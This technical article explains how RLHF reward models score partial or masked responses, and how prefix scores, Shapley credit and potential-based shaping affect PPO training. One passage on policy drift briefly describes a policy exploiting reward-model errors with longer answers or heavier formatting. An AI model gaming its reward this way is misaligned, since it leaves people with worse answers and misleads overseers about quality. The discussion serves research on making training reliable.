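# Scoring masked and truncated text with reward models during training

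## How reward models are trained, and why training methods show them altered text

A reward model is a language model adapted to output one number for a prompt and a response. The number estimates how much a person, or an AI system standing in for one, would like the response. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, a language model called the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

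Reward models learn from complete responses, but several training methods need them to score altered text, such as the first half of a response, a response with a sentence missing, or a response to a prompt with most of its words blanked out. Researchers then use these scores in training much as they would ordinary ones. It is not clear that the scores can be treated this way, and any errors in them affect what the policy, or the reward model itself, learns.

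### Preference training

The training data are comparisons. Each item holds a prompt and two complete responses, and a judge has marked one of the two as better. Nobody writes down a score, so the scores have to come from the choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), lets the score rᵢ take any value, and the formula becomes

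P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, winner) − r(prompt, loser) )

If the winner scores 3 and the loser 1, the model assigns the judge's choice a probability of about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With the scores reversed, the loss is 2.13.

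The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing without another score to compare it with. The loss compares only pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, never a response with a fragment of itself.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) builds a reward model from a pre-trained transformer by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The last token is usually the end-of-sequence marker, which closes a response. The linear layer can also produce a number at every earlier token, but Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that standard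 training computes the loss from the final token alone. Two reward models trained only on complete responses can therefore give the same score to every complete response but differ by any amount partway through.

### From one score to a trained policy

The most common algorithm for the next stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It raises or lowers the probability of each token the policy wrote, and limits how far one update can go. PPO needs a reward at every token, but the reward model gives one score for the whole response. According to *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), open-source implementations assign that whole score to the last token.

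To this they add a penalty at each token, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write the combined reward as follows:

reward at token t = −β · log( π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ) + (the reward model's score if t is the last token, otherwise 0)

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to token yₜ given everything before it, π_ref(yₜ) is the probability under a reference model, often a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the reward when the policy gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does.

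Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg with a soft yolk, and the policy answers in three sentences:

- A: Boil the egg for seven minutes.
- B: Then put it in cold water.
- C: That stops the yolk from cooking any further.

Suppose the reward model gives this answer a score of 3 (an invented figure). Ignoring the KL penalty, the last of the answer's roughly two dozen tokens receives a reward of 3, and every other token receives 0. This reward is sparse, and it doesn't show whether the 3 came from the right cooking time, the cold water or the explanation. Working out which parts of the answer produced the score is called credit assignment. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The word "Yes" answers the question but receives 0, while the end-of-sequence marker receives the full 0.8.

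PPO partly addresses this problem by training a second network, the value model, to predict at each point in the response the reward still to come. The policy update then depends on how far the outcome is above or below that prediction. But the value model has to learn its predictions from the same end-of-response rewards. Other algorithms, such as GRPO, compare each response with others to the same prompt and give every token in it the same credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. Outputs have since become much longer. Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at around 500 tokens, a solution to a hard competition math problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and a multi-turn session with tool use at 100,000 to 500,000.

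A dense reward, given at many tokens or spans within the response, would ease the problem. People could label the spans by hand, but Cao and colleagues note that this is expensive. An existing reward model needs no new labels, so researchers alter the response, score it again, and attribute the change in score to the altered part.

### Four kinds of altered text

The simplest way to alter a response is to cut it short. A prefix is the first part of a response, up to some token, and a response of T tokens has T of them. Li and colleagues score each prefix with an unmodified reward model and reward each token with the difference between the score just after it and the score just before. In practice, this takes one call to the reward model rather than T. In the transformers that serve as reward models, the internal state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a single pass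 over the whole response computes the state for every prefix. The method therefore needs almost no extra computation, which explains much of its appeal.

Removing material from the middle takes more computation. A subset query is a call to the reward model on a response with some parts missing, not only the end. Filler is whatever takes the place of the missing parts, even if that is nothing. Cao and colleagues use blank spaces as filler and compute Shapley values from the scores, which credit each part with its average contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added. N parts have 2^N subsets, so three sentences have 8 and two dozen tokens have more than 16 million. Cao and colleagues therefore work with phrases or whole sentences when responses are long, and group these parts so that the number of calls grows with N² rather than 2^N.

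A version that takes less compute estimates the effect of removing each token separately. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) define a token's influence as the drop in reward when a padding token replaces it. They apply this to a process reward model, which scores reasoning step by step. Computing these drops directly takes a separate call to the model for each of the N tokens. Wu and colleagues instead estimate all N drops at once from the gradient of the reward, which measures how fast the reward changes as each token's internal representation changes. This takes one forward and one backward pass, but gives only a linear approximation to the score of the altered text.

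Researchers usually alter prompts to find out how much of a score depends on the question. A reward model can reduce its training loss while ignoring prompts, because the pairs in a dataset mostly contain different responses and learning which responses look better is enough. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, delete growing shares of the prompt, starting from its beginning, and record how often the model still picks the better response. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removes the question entirely. Both are diagnostic tests that take two reward model calls per pair for each version of the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, apply the same idea to training. They swap in other prompts from the dataset, estimate how much of the score gap remains, and update the reward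 model first on pairs where that part is small. Unlike many masked prompts, the swapped prompts are ordinary text.

The remaining kind of altered text is an unwanted result of length limits. Training runs cap the number of tokens a policy may write, and a response that reaches the cap breaks off without its end-of-sequence marker. The reward model scores it once, like any other response, so there are no extra calls. But the reward model's training loss was applied at that marker. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) calls the reward of a response without one undefined, and describes a trick that replaces it with a constant −1. *DAPO* (2025), however, reports that penalizing cut-off responses adds noise, since sound reasoning may be penalized only for reaching the limit. It trains on rule-based correctness rewards and uses no preference model.

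### Altered text and policy drift

An input is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the model's training inputs, so that the training data do not determine the output for it. A response with blanks in the middle is out-of-distribution from the first blank onward. A prefix is less so, because the model processed the same tokens in the same order whenever it scored the full response, but the model was not trained to output a score where the prefix ends.

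Even a very small alteration can affect how reward models score a response. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how much higher reward models score a response under its own prompt than under a random one, then repeated this with only the end-of-sequence marker removed. The margin shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use such a marker, and by 0.57 in the fifth.

Cao and colleagues list as one limitation of their method that it assumes the reward model can score partial sequences meaningfully. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) face the same issue outside RLHF in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*. They reward an exploring agent by masking one past observation in the input to a sequence model and measuring how much worse the model's later predictions become. Their proofs assume that the mask removes that observation's contribution and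 nothing else, which is not guaranteed if the model never saw masks in training.

Most discussion of out-of-distribution inputs in RLHF concerns policy drift rather than altered text. As training proceeds, the policy's complete responses move away from those in the preference data while the reward model stays fixed. The reward model's errors grow, and the policy can exploit them, for instance with longer answers or heavier formatting that raise the score without improving the content. One common defence is a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* explains that this also keeps the policy's outputs near the samples the reward model was trained on. Another defence is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and update the reward model.

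Neither the KL penalty nor collecting fresh comparisons helps much with altered text. Even on the first step of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model and the KL penalty is zero, the training method can blank out the middle sentence of a response and produce text unlike anything in the preference data. Fresh comparisons between complete responses would not add examples of such text.

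Nikulkov proposes that the score of a prefix should equal the expected final reward over the possible continuations of the response. That expectation depends on the policy that writes the continuation, so a score that is correct early in training can be wrong for the same prefix later, after the policy has changed.

### What should "A and C without B" score?

The egg answer has three sentences and so eight subsets, counting the empty one.

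| Parts kept | Text that remains | Prefix? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (nothing) | yes, the empty one |
| A | Boil the egg for seven minutes. | yes |
| B | Then put it in cold water. | no |
| C | That stops the yolk from cooking any further. | no |
| A, B | Boil the egg for seven minutes. Then put it in cold water. | yes |
| A, C | Boil the egg for seven minutes. That stops the yolk from cooking any further. | no |
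| B, C | Then put it in cold water. That stops the yolk from cooking any further. | no |
| A, B, C | the whole answer | yes |

Under Nikulkov's proposal, the score of prefix A is the average final score of answers that begin with A. It is not a rating of A as a complete reply, though A would be a usable but curt one if the policy stopped there.

"A and C without B" is harder because it is false when read as a finished answer. The word "that" now refers to the boiling, and boiling does not stop a yolk from cooking. A sensible judge would lower the score, say to 0.5. Sentence B would then get credit for the difference, 2.5 of the 3 points.

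Cao and colleagues suggest another meaning as the ideal, but use blank spaces in practice. Under this ideal, A and C stay fixed, the policy writes the missing part, and the score is the expected reward. If the policy can see C when it fills the gap, it will nearly always write something about cold water, because C makes little sense otherwise. The score might be 2.8, and B's credit falls to 0.2. But policies write from left to right, and one that continues from A alone might produce "Peel it and add salt", which makes C false again, so the expected score falls somewhere in between.

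All three numbers are reasonable things to measure. Zhang makes the general point that changing what replaces the original action, or the policy that continues afterwards, changes the quantity being measured, and warns against treating such quantities as one unspecified "credit". A full-text reward model will output a number for A, a blank and C, but its training included no comparison that would make that number correspond to any of the three.

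## What preference training leaves undetermined about partial text

A reward model trained only on complete responses still outputs a score for a partial response, but its training loss does not determine that score. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved this for prefixes. The paper studies reward-guided decoding, which uses a reward model to steer a language model without changing the language model's weights. At each step, the method adds a multiple of the reward model's score for the text so far to the log-probability of each candidate token. Both this method and dense-reward training need a score for every prefix, and the theorem applies to both.

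### A theorem about prefixes

A reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give any real number as the score for any prefix (Theorem 1 of the paper).

The proof splits a score into contributions from single tokens:

score of the first i tokens = r₁ + r₂ + … + rᵢ

Here rⱼ is the contribution of token j, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Preference training determines the left-hand side only when the text is a complete response, so a response of T tokens gives one equation for T unknowns. Responses with the same opening share some unknowns, but each has its own end-of-sequence marker, whose contribution can make up any difference between the left-hand side and the sum of the other contributions.

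The egg answer from the previous section scores 3 as a whole. If the empty response counts as 0, these three sets of prefix scores all have the same training loss:

| Score of A | Score of A, B | Score of A, B, C | Credit for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 10 | −4 | 3 | 10, −14, 7 |

The scores 0, 0, 3 are the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, in which only the full response gets a nonzero score. In decoding, every candidate token then gets a bonus of 0 until the last token, so the language model writes as if it had no reward model up to that point. In a training method that rewards each token with the change in score, the policy receives the sparse reward that researchers wanted to replace. The problem with the scores 10, −4, 3 is harder to spot because they look like a dense reward, but they penalize the cold water by 14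 points for no reason.

The preference loss contains no term for prefixes, so the scores of all prefixes can change without affecting the loss, provided that no prefix is also a complete response in the data. "Boil the egg for seven minutes." could be either a complete response or the start of a longer one, and only the end-of-sequence marker distinguishes the two.

Preference training leaves even the scores of complete responses partly undetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that one can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the preference loss. One could add that constant to the complete responses and not to their prefixes, so the jump in score at the end of a response is also undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which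 fixes the level of the scores for complete responses but not for prefixes.

### How training settles the scores in practice

Theorem 1 is about the loss, which a huge set of functions minimises, including one that scores every prefix by its number of vowels. Fine-tuning a transformer will not produce that function. Gradient descent arrives at one particular function, which depends on the pretrained weights, the architecture and the data. The theorem therefore shows that minimising the loss doesn't guarantee meaningful prefix scores, but not that a trained network's prefix scores are random, or even bad.

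Shared weights are one reason to expect some order. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as an inner product ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the network's internal state at the last token and u is the weight vector of the final linear layer. Their analysis finds that training moves the score of a response mainly through these internal states, and depends less on its exact tokens. The simplest case is easy to work out. Hold the rest of the network fixed and take one gradient step of size η on u, for one comparison. The score of any other text v changes by

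η · σ(r_loser − r_winner) · ⟨h_v, h_winner − h_loser⟩

The scored text v can be a prefix or a response with blanks in it. If the network represents a prefix much like a good finished answer, the prefix will tend to score like one. But preference training compares the network's states at the ends of the preferred and rejected responses, and the direction that separates good from bad there may not separate them in the middle of a sentence.

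Pretraining has more influence where preference data are scarce. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed this with one-word answers, which are complete responses but probably rare in preference data. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings, then used them to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma-based model, the Llama-based model ranked words about freedom and achievement higher and words about love and relationships lower. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave such words already differed in the same way. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a Qwen-based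 model differed from both.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in how ten open reward models scored one-word answers, and a tendency to overvalue frequent tokens. Preference data constrain the scores of most prefixes even less than those of one-word answers, because none of the compared responses end at those prefixes.

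Reward models that differ only in random seed can also disagree about which response is best. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. Accuracy on held-out summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new summaries was best. The experiment tested only complete summaries, but it gives little reason to expect reward models to agree on prefixes.

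Prefixes do tend to score lower the earlier they end, though. In an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reward model with 1 billion parameters scores a short summary −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 just before the closing question mark, 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence marker. Scores before the marker were almost always negative for every policy and reward model in the study. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) also report in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that earlier tokens tend to score lower, and attribute this to the text being less complete.

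These scores carry some signal, because incompleteness is a real property of the text, but they are misleading when used to assign credit to individual tokens. The question mark alone adds 2.07 points, more than a third of the total rise from the first token to the last.

Yuan and colleagues traced a training failure to a value model whose predictions rose along the response. The value model had started as a copy of the reward model, a common choice in PPO. Because its predictions kept rising, each new token seemed to improve on the previous prediction. These apparent gains added up most for early tokens, and the policy learned to write shorter answers and solved fewer problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. Yuan and colleagues then trained the value model on the actual rewards of sampled responses before PPO began, and also changed how PPO passes reward back along a response.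 Together, these changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0.

Rashid and colleagues showed two participants pairs of summaries, some cut to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and asked them to pick the more promising one. A full-text reward model agreed with their choices 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut summaries, respectively, and 80% of the time on whole ones. These figures are rough because there were only 40 examples in all and the participants had to guess how each cut summary would continue. They fit with larger tests by Nikulkov, in which ordinary reward models picked the better response from its first half 48% to 60% of the time.

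### Three candidates for the right score

Judging whether a prefix score is wrong requires a definition of the right score, and researchers have proposed at least three. Suppose the policy has just written sentence A, "Boil the egg for seven minutes." A quarter of the time, it then advises moving the egg to cold water, and the full response scores 3. Otherwise it advises leaving the egg in the hot pan, and the full response scores −1.

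One candidate is the average score of sampled completions, which is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0. Another is the score of the best completion, which is 3.

The remaining candidate is the chance that the prefix belongs to the preferred response. Rashid and colleagues arrive at it by retraining: they cut the winner and the loser of each comparison to the same length, keep the label, and apply the usual loss. Their Lemma 2 states that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

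σ( r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2) ) = P( the response with prefix 1 beats the response with prefix 2 )

where the probability comes from the preference data. This target needs a rival. Take an opening that always leads to a response scoring 0, and a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model. The response that begins with A wins with probability 0.25 × σ(3) + 0.75 × σ(−1), or about 0.44, so A should score 0.24 less than its rival. The average makes the two openings equal, while the best completion puts A 3 points ahead.

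*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, a later paper by Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), argues for scoring partial text by its best completion and against both other targets, including their own earlier one. In its example against the average, one opening leads to responses scoring 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a score of 4. The second opening has the higher average, 4 against 0, although only the first can lead to the best response. The paper also objects that the average depends on the policy, which is what needs improving.

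A dataset with three comparisons serves as a counterexample to Lemma 2. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two poor responses that begin like the best. The opening of the best response therefore wins only one comparison in three and gets a lower score than the mediocre opening. Its score depends on how many bad endings follow it in the dataset.

Both examples are correct, but whether they count as failures depends on what the score is for. If the policy will go wrong half the time after the first opening, a guaranteed 4 is better. Scoring a prefix by its best completion is right only if the policy will choose well from there on. It also gives most prefixes similar scores, because a response can nearly always recover with "Sorry, ignore that" and a perfect answer. Searching for the highest score under a learned reward model also tends to find completions that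 the model overrates.

Scoring partial text by its best completion also works poorly for credit assignment, because no token can receive positive credit. Every completion of a longer prefix is also a completion of any shorter prefix it extends, so the best achievable score can only stay the same or fall as the response grows.

The KL penalty in RLHF leads to a value between the average and the best. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each complete response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(score/β). To reproduce that policy token by token, a prefix needs the score

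β · log( average of exp(score/β) over the reference model's completions )

If the reference model continues A with the probabilities above and β is 1, this comes to 1.67. A very large β brings it close to the average, and a very small β brings it close to the best. Rashid and colleagues note that the number of terms in the exact sums grows exponentially with response length, so nobody can compute them in practice.

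Lemma 2 also has a problem, because a single score per prefix cannot match the prefix's win probability against every rival. The response that begins with A wins with probability 0.22 against an opening that always leads to a response scoring 2, so A would have to score 0.72. Against the rival worth 0, A had to score −0.24. A more flexible network doesn't help, because the formula allows only one score for A. The score that training gives A is therefore a compromise that depends on which rivals are in the data.

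The lemma also covers prefixes of different lengths, while the loss in the paper compares only prefixes of the same length. As long as both responses extend past the prefixes being compared, adding one constant to the scores of all five-token prefixes for a prompt, and another to those of all six-token prefixes, doesn't change the loss. This is harmless in decoding, since all candidates at a given step have the same length. But a method that credits each token with the change in score from one prefix to the next would include those arbitrary constants in the credit.

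The average changes during training. If the policy learns to follow A with the cold water three times in four, the average score of A rises from 0 to 2, though neither A nor the reward model has changed. Nikulkov, who favours this target, acknowledges that it measures the expected outcome, not the prefix's intrinsic quality. In Nikulkov's PPO runs, a frozen model trained towards the average still worked well as a value model, so the drift may be tolerable in practice.

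If a reward model learns averages from a preference dataset, those averages depend on which models wrote the responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses summarisation data whose training comparisons involve 47 different pairs of policies. Lemma 2's target also depends on who wrote the responses, but at least it stays fixed while the policy trains.

### Parts missing from the middle

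Theorem 1 is about prefixes, but the shorter argument for it also applies to responses with a part removed. The loss has no term for such text, so it does not constrain the text's score.

Choosing a target is harder for text with a sentence missing from the middle than for a prefix. The policy can continue a prefix into a complete response, but if sentence B is removed from between A and C, nothing the policy writes after C will restore it. Training data are also less useful. The network's output at each token depends only on the text so far, so every complete response is also a training example for all its prefixes. It isn't one for A and C without B, because every position that depends on A and C also depends on B.

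An average score depends on how one fills the gap, as in the egg answer. Suppose that after A the policy writes the cold water step with probability 0.25 and "Peel it and add salt" with probability 0.75, and that C is then put back after either one. If these versions score 3 and 0.5 respectively, the weighted average is about 1.1.

Bayes' rule also takes C into account:

P(filling, given A and C) ∝ P(filling, given A) × P(C, given A and the filling)

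Suppose the policy would write C with probability 0.4 after the cold water, but only 0.01 after the salt. By Bayes' rule, the cold water then has a probability of 0.93, and the average rises to 2.8. Sentence B's credit is 0.2 with Bayes' rule and 1.9 without it. The policy can easily fill the gap from A alone. To follow Bayes' rule, it would have to generate many fillings and give almost no weight to most of them, since few make the exact words of C likely.

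The score of the highest-scoring filling is not a useful target for masked text. The original sentence is always one of the candidate fillings, so this score is at least as high as the full response's. Masking a sentence therefore never lowers the score, and no part of a response can earn positive credit.

Lemma 2's approach can in principle be extended by removing parts from both responses in a comparison and keeping the label. But a dataset will rarely contain several responses that share A and C and differ only in the text between them, so the scores would depend heavily on how the network generalises.

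Both averages also change when the policy changes. If the policy learns to write the cold water three-quarters of the time, the simpler average rises to 2.4, and B's credit drops from 1.9 to 0.6 even though the response hasn't changed.

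## When wrong intermediate scores leave the best policy unchanged

The egg answer had three very different sets of prefix scores, but the credits in each set added up to 3. This fixed total is the main argument for using unchecked prefix scores. If each token's reward is the change in score from one prefix to the next, an error in a prefix score raises one token's reward and lowers the next token's by the same amount. The errors cancel, so the policy that earns the most reward is the same as with the sparse reward. The argument is correct, but it applies only to the best possible policy, and a training run can still go wrong before reaching that policy.

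### How the errors cancel

Let S₀ be the reward model's score for the prompt alone, Sₜ its score for the prompt plus the first t tokens, and S_T its score for the complete response. Token t receives Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁. Over the whole response, the rewards add up to

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_T₋₁) = S_T − S₀

In the sum of the rewards, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain. Li and colleagues use this sum to defend their method. The policy doesn't choose the prompt, so it cannot affect S₀, the first score. For any policy, the expected total is the sparse reward's expected total minus the same constant, and the KL penalty is the same under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

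This derivation holds even if the intermediate scores are meaningless. For example, the reward model could score unfinished text by counting vowels, as long as it scored complete responses properly. But the cancellation requires later rewards to count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which shrinks rewards by 1% per token, an error of 2 adds 2 at one token and subtracts only 1.98 at the next. Language model training usually avoids this by setting γ to 1, as Cao and colleagues do.

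### Potential-based shaping

The cancellation is a special case of an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an experiment in which shaping went badly wrong. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Similarly, a policy that received the full score of every prefix, instead of the change in score, could collect more reward by writing longer answers.

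Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Whatever Φ is, the optimal policy stays the same. The cyclist would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

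In text generation, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. The rewards of Li and colleagues follow when γ is 1 and Φ is the reward model's score for unfinished text and 0 for a finished response. The last token then correctly receives S_T + 0 − S_T₋₁. Klassen lists the 0 as a condition of the undiscounted case. If Φ were S_T at the end, the last token would receive S_T twice, and the KL penalty would count for half as much relative to the score.

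A token's advantage is the expected future reward after the policy writes it, minus the expected future reward at the prefix before it. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that shaping lowers both quantities by Φ(s) for every policy, not only the optimal one, so the advantage does not change. An algorithm given the exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping.

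In practice, algorithms have to estimate advantages from samples, and a good potential can help. Suppose Φ is the average final score of the policy's completions, the target that Nikulkov favours for prefix scores. Schulman and colleagues show that a token's expected effect then appears entirely in its own reward, and the rewards that follow average zero. The algorithm can therefore estimate a token's advantage without waiting for the end of the response. With a poor potential, each token's reward contains errors that the algorithm has to average out or learn to predict.

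### What remains of an error in PPO

PPO usually estimates advantages with the method that Schulman and colleagues describe, generalised advantage estimation. It uses the value model's prediction Vₜ of the reward still to come after t tokens. With γ at 1, each token has a one-step surprise

δₜ = (reward at token t) + Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

and its estimated advantage is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 counts all later rewards in full. A smaller λ relies more on the value model, which reduces noise but introduces bias if the predictions are wrong.

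Now suppose the reward model scores the prefix A, B of the egg answer 2 points too high, and the value model has not yet learned to expect this. The full stop that ends B gains 2 points of reward, and the first word of C loses 2. The estimated advantages change as follows:

| λ | Token before the full stop | Full stop that ends B | First word of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.95 | +0.095 | +0.1 | −2 |
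| 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The −2 introduces no bias, even though it looks like the worst number in the table. It depends only on the prefix A, B, so whichever word the policy writes next gets the same −2. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't favour any of them, so the average update doesn't change. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any quantity that depends only on what came before the action. In a single sample, though, the −2 pushes down the probability of whichever word the policy wrote, so training typically becomes noisier.

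The +0.1 is smaller but does introduce bias. It equals (1 − λ) × 2, and the full stop receives it only because that token completes the overrated prefix. A different token would have produced a prefix without the error. The policy therefore learns to write the full stop slightly too often, and more samples will not correct this while the value model stays the same.

Earlier tokens also get some of the extra advantage, because they made the overrated prefix more likely. If words and full stops count as tokens, B ends at the 14th token, and the extra advantage over those 14 tokens adds up to 2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁴), or about 1.02. The answer's score of 3, spread over its two dozen tokens, is 0.125 per token, so a bias of 0.1 on one token is not negligible. An error of 2 is plausible, since a single question mark raised one summary's score by 2.07.

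If eₜ is the error in the score of the first t tokens, the advantage of token t changes by

−eₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(eₜ + λeₜ₊₁ + λ²eₜ₊₂ + …)

where the error for the complete response is 0. The term before the bracketed sum only adds noise, and the sum itself is the source of bias.

Preference training does not rule out a constant offset between the scores of unfinished and finished text, and this formula covers that error too. Suppose the reward model scores all unfinished text 2 points too low. If the policy ends its response now, the biased part is 0, because no unfinished prefix follows. If it writes 20 more tokens before ending, the biased part for the first of them is −2 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about −1.28. This offset pushes the policy towards short answers regardless of quality, and an offset in the other direction favours long ones.

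These changes all disappear once the value model has learned the errors. If it predicts 2 points less future reward after the prefix A, B, the lower prediction cancels the reward error in each δ. Errors that follow a pattern, such as a bonus for punctuation, should be easier to learn than errors specific to one piece of text, which the policy may never write again.

The prefix scores and the value model's predictions enter δ in the same way. With the dense reward, δₜ contains (Vₜ + Sₜ) − (Vₜ₋₁ + Sₜ₋₁) for every token before the last, so training on changes in prefix score with a value model V gives exactly the same advantages as training on the sparse reward with V + S in place of V. Similarly, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several other algorithms, a learner that starts from value estimates based on the potential makes the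 same updates as one that receives shaping rewards.

The equivalence also applies to the training failure that Yuan and colleagues traced to a value model copied from the reward model. Dense rewards from that reward model, combined with a value model that starts at zero, would produce the same advantages at the start of training as the copied value model. Using both the dense rewards and the copied value model would count the prefix scores twice, so the 0.1 in the example would become 0.2.

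Setting λ to 1 removes the bias whatever the value model predicts, but it also removes most of the reason for using a dense reward. Every token's estimate then contains the full final score, and the prefix scores only change what the algorithm subtracts from it.

### Credit that depends on later text

Cao and colleagues compute Shapley values from the complete response and give each part's value as a reward at its last token. Their Theorem 3.1 states that this preserves the optimal policy. In the proof, they cite potential-based shaping and try to show that the added reward has that form, but they instead show that the Shapley values add up to the full score. This is enough to prove the theorem, because every complete response then gets the same total under both rewards, so every policy has the same expected total and the best policy is the same.

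It is not enough for PPO, whose update for a token counts only the rewards from that token onwards. Normally this is harmless, because a token cannot change rewards the policy has already received. With Shapley values, a token can change those earlier rewards, because the credit for an early sentence depends on the sentences after it.

Suppose a policy is writing a two-sentence answer about boiling an egg. It has written "Boil the egg for seven minutes." (A) and now chooses between "Then put it in cold water." (B) and "Soft yolks need seven minutes." (D). A scores 1 on its own. Adding B raises the score by 2 points because it completes the instructions, though B means little alone. Adding D, which makes sense alone, raises the score by only 1. In a two-sentence answer, a sentence's Shapley value is the average of its score alone and the points it adds to the other sentence.

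| Second sentence | Its score alone | Score of both sentences | Credit for A | Credit for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The answer with B is a point better than the answer with D, and the credits correctly add up to 3 and 2. But the policy has already written A when it chooses the second sentence, so the update compares only B's credit of 1 with D's credit of 1.5. Training therefore pushes the policy towards D, which gives the worse answer. Most of the benefit of B is credited to A, where it has no effect on the choice between B and D.

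Setting λ to 1 does not help, and neither does a perfect value model, since its prediction after A is the same whichever sentence follows. Counting all rewards, including earlier ones, would fix the problem, but then every token would receive the full score, as it does with the sparse reward. Cao and colleagues mix Shapley values with the sparse reward, giving the Shapley part a weight of 0.8 on two tasks and 1 on the third. At 0.8, B gets 1.4 and D gets 1.6, so training still favors D. In this example, the weight would have to be below two-thirds for training to favor B. These invented scores show that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens.

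Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, do try to construct a potential. They use Shapley values or a similar method to compute how much each token contributed to the score, and define Φ at a prefix as a weighted sum of its tokens' contributions. But they compute these contributions from the complete response, so Φ is not a function of the prefix alone. In the egg example, Φ would have to rise by 2 over sentence A if B follows and by 0.5 if D follows, although the text through A is identical in both cases.

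In practice, Koo and colleagues also use rewards that differ from the contributions in the proof. They turn the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiply each share by the full score. The rewards still add up to the full score, but when that score is negative, the token that helped most receives the largest penalty.

Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward without the potential-based form can change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. Text generation allows such an assumption because tokens are only appended, so each response has exactly one history. This is why the theorem of Cao and colleagues requires only equal totals. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) lists extensions in which the potential also depends on the action or the time step. Both are available to the learner when it acts, but the rest of the response is not.

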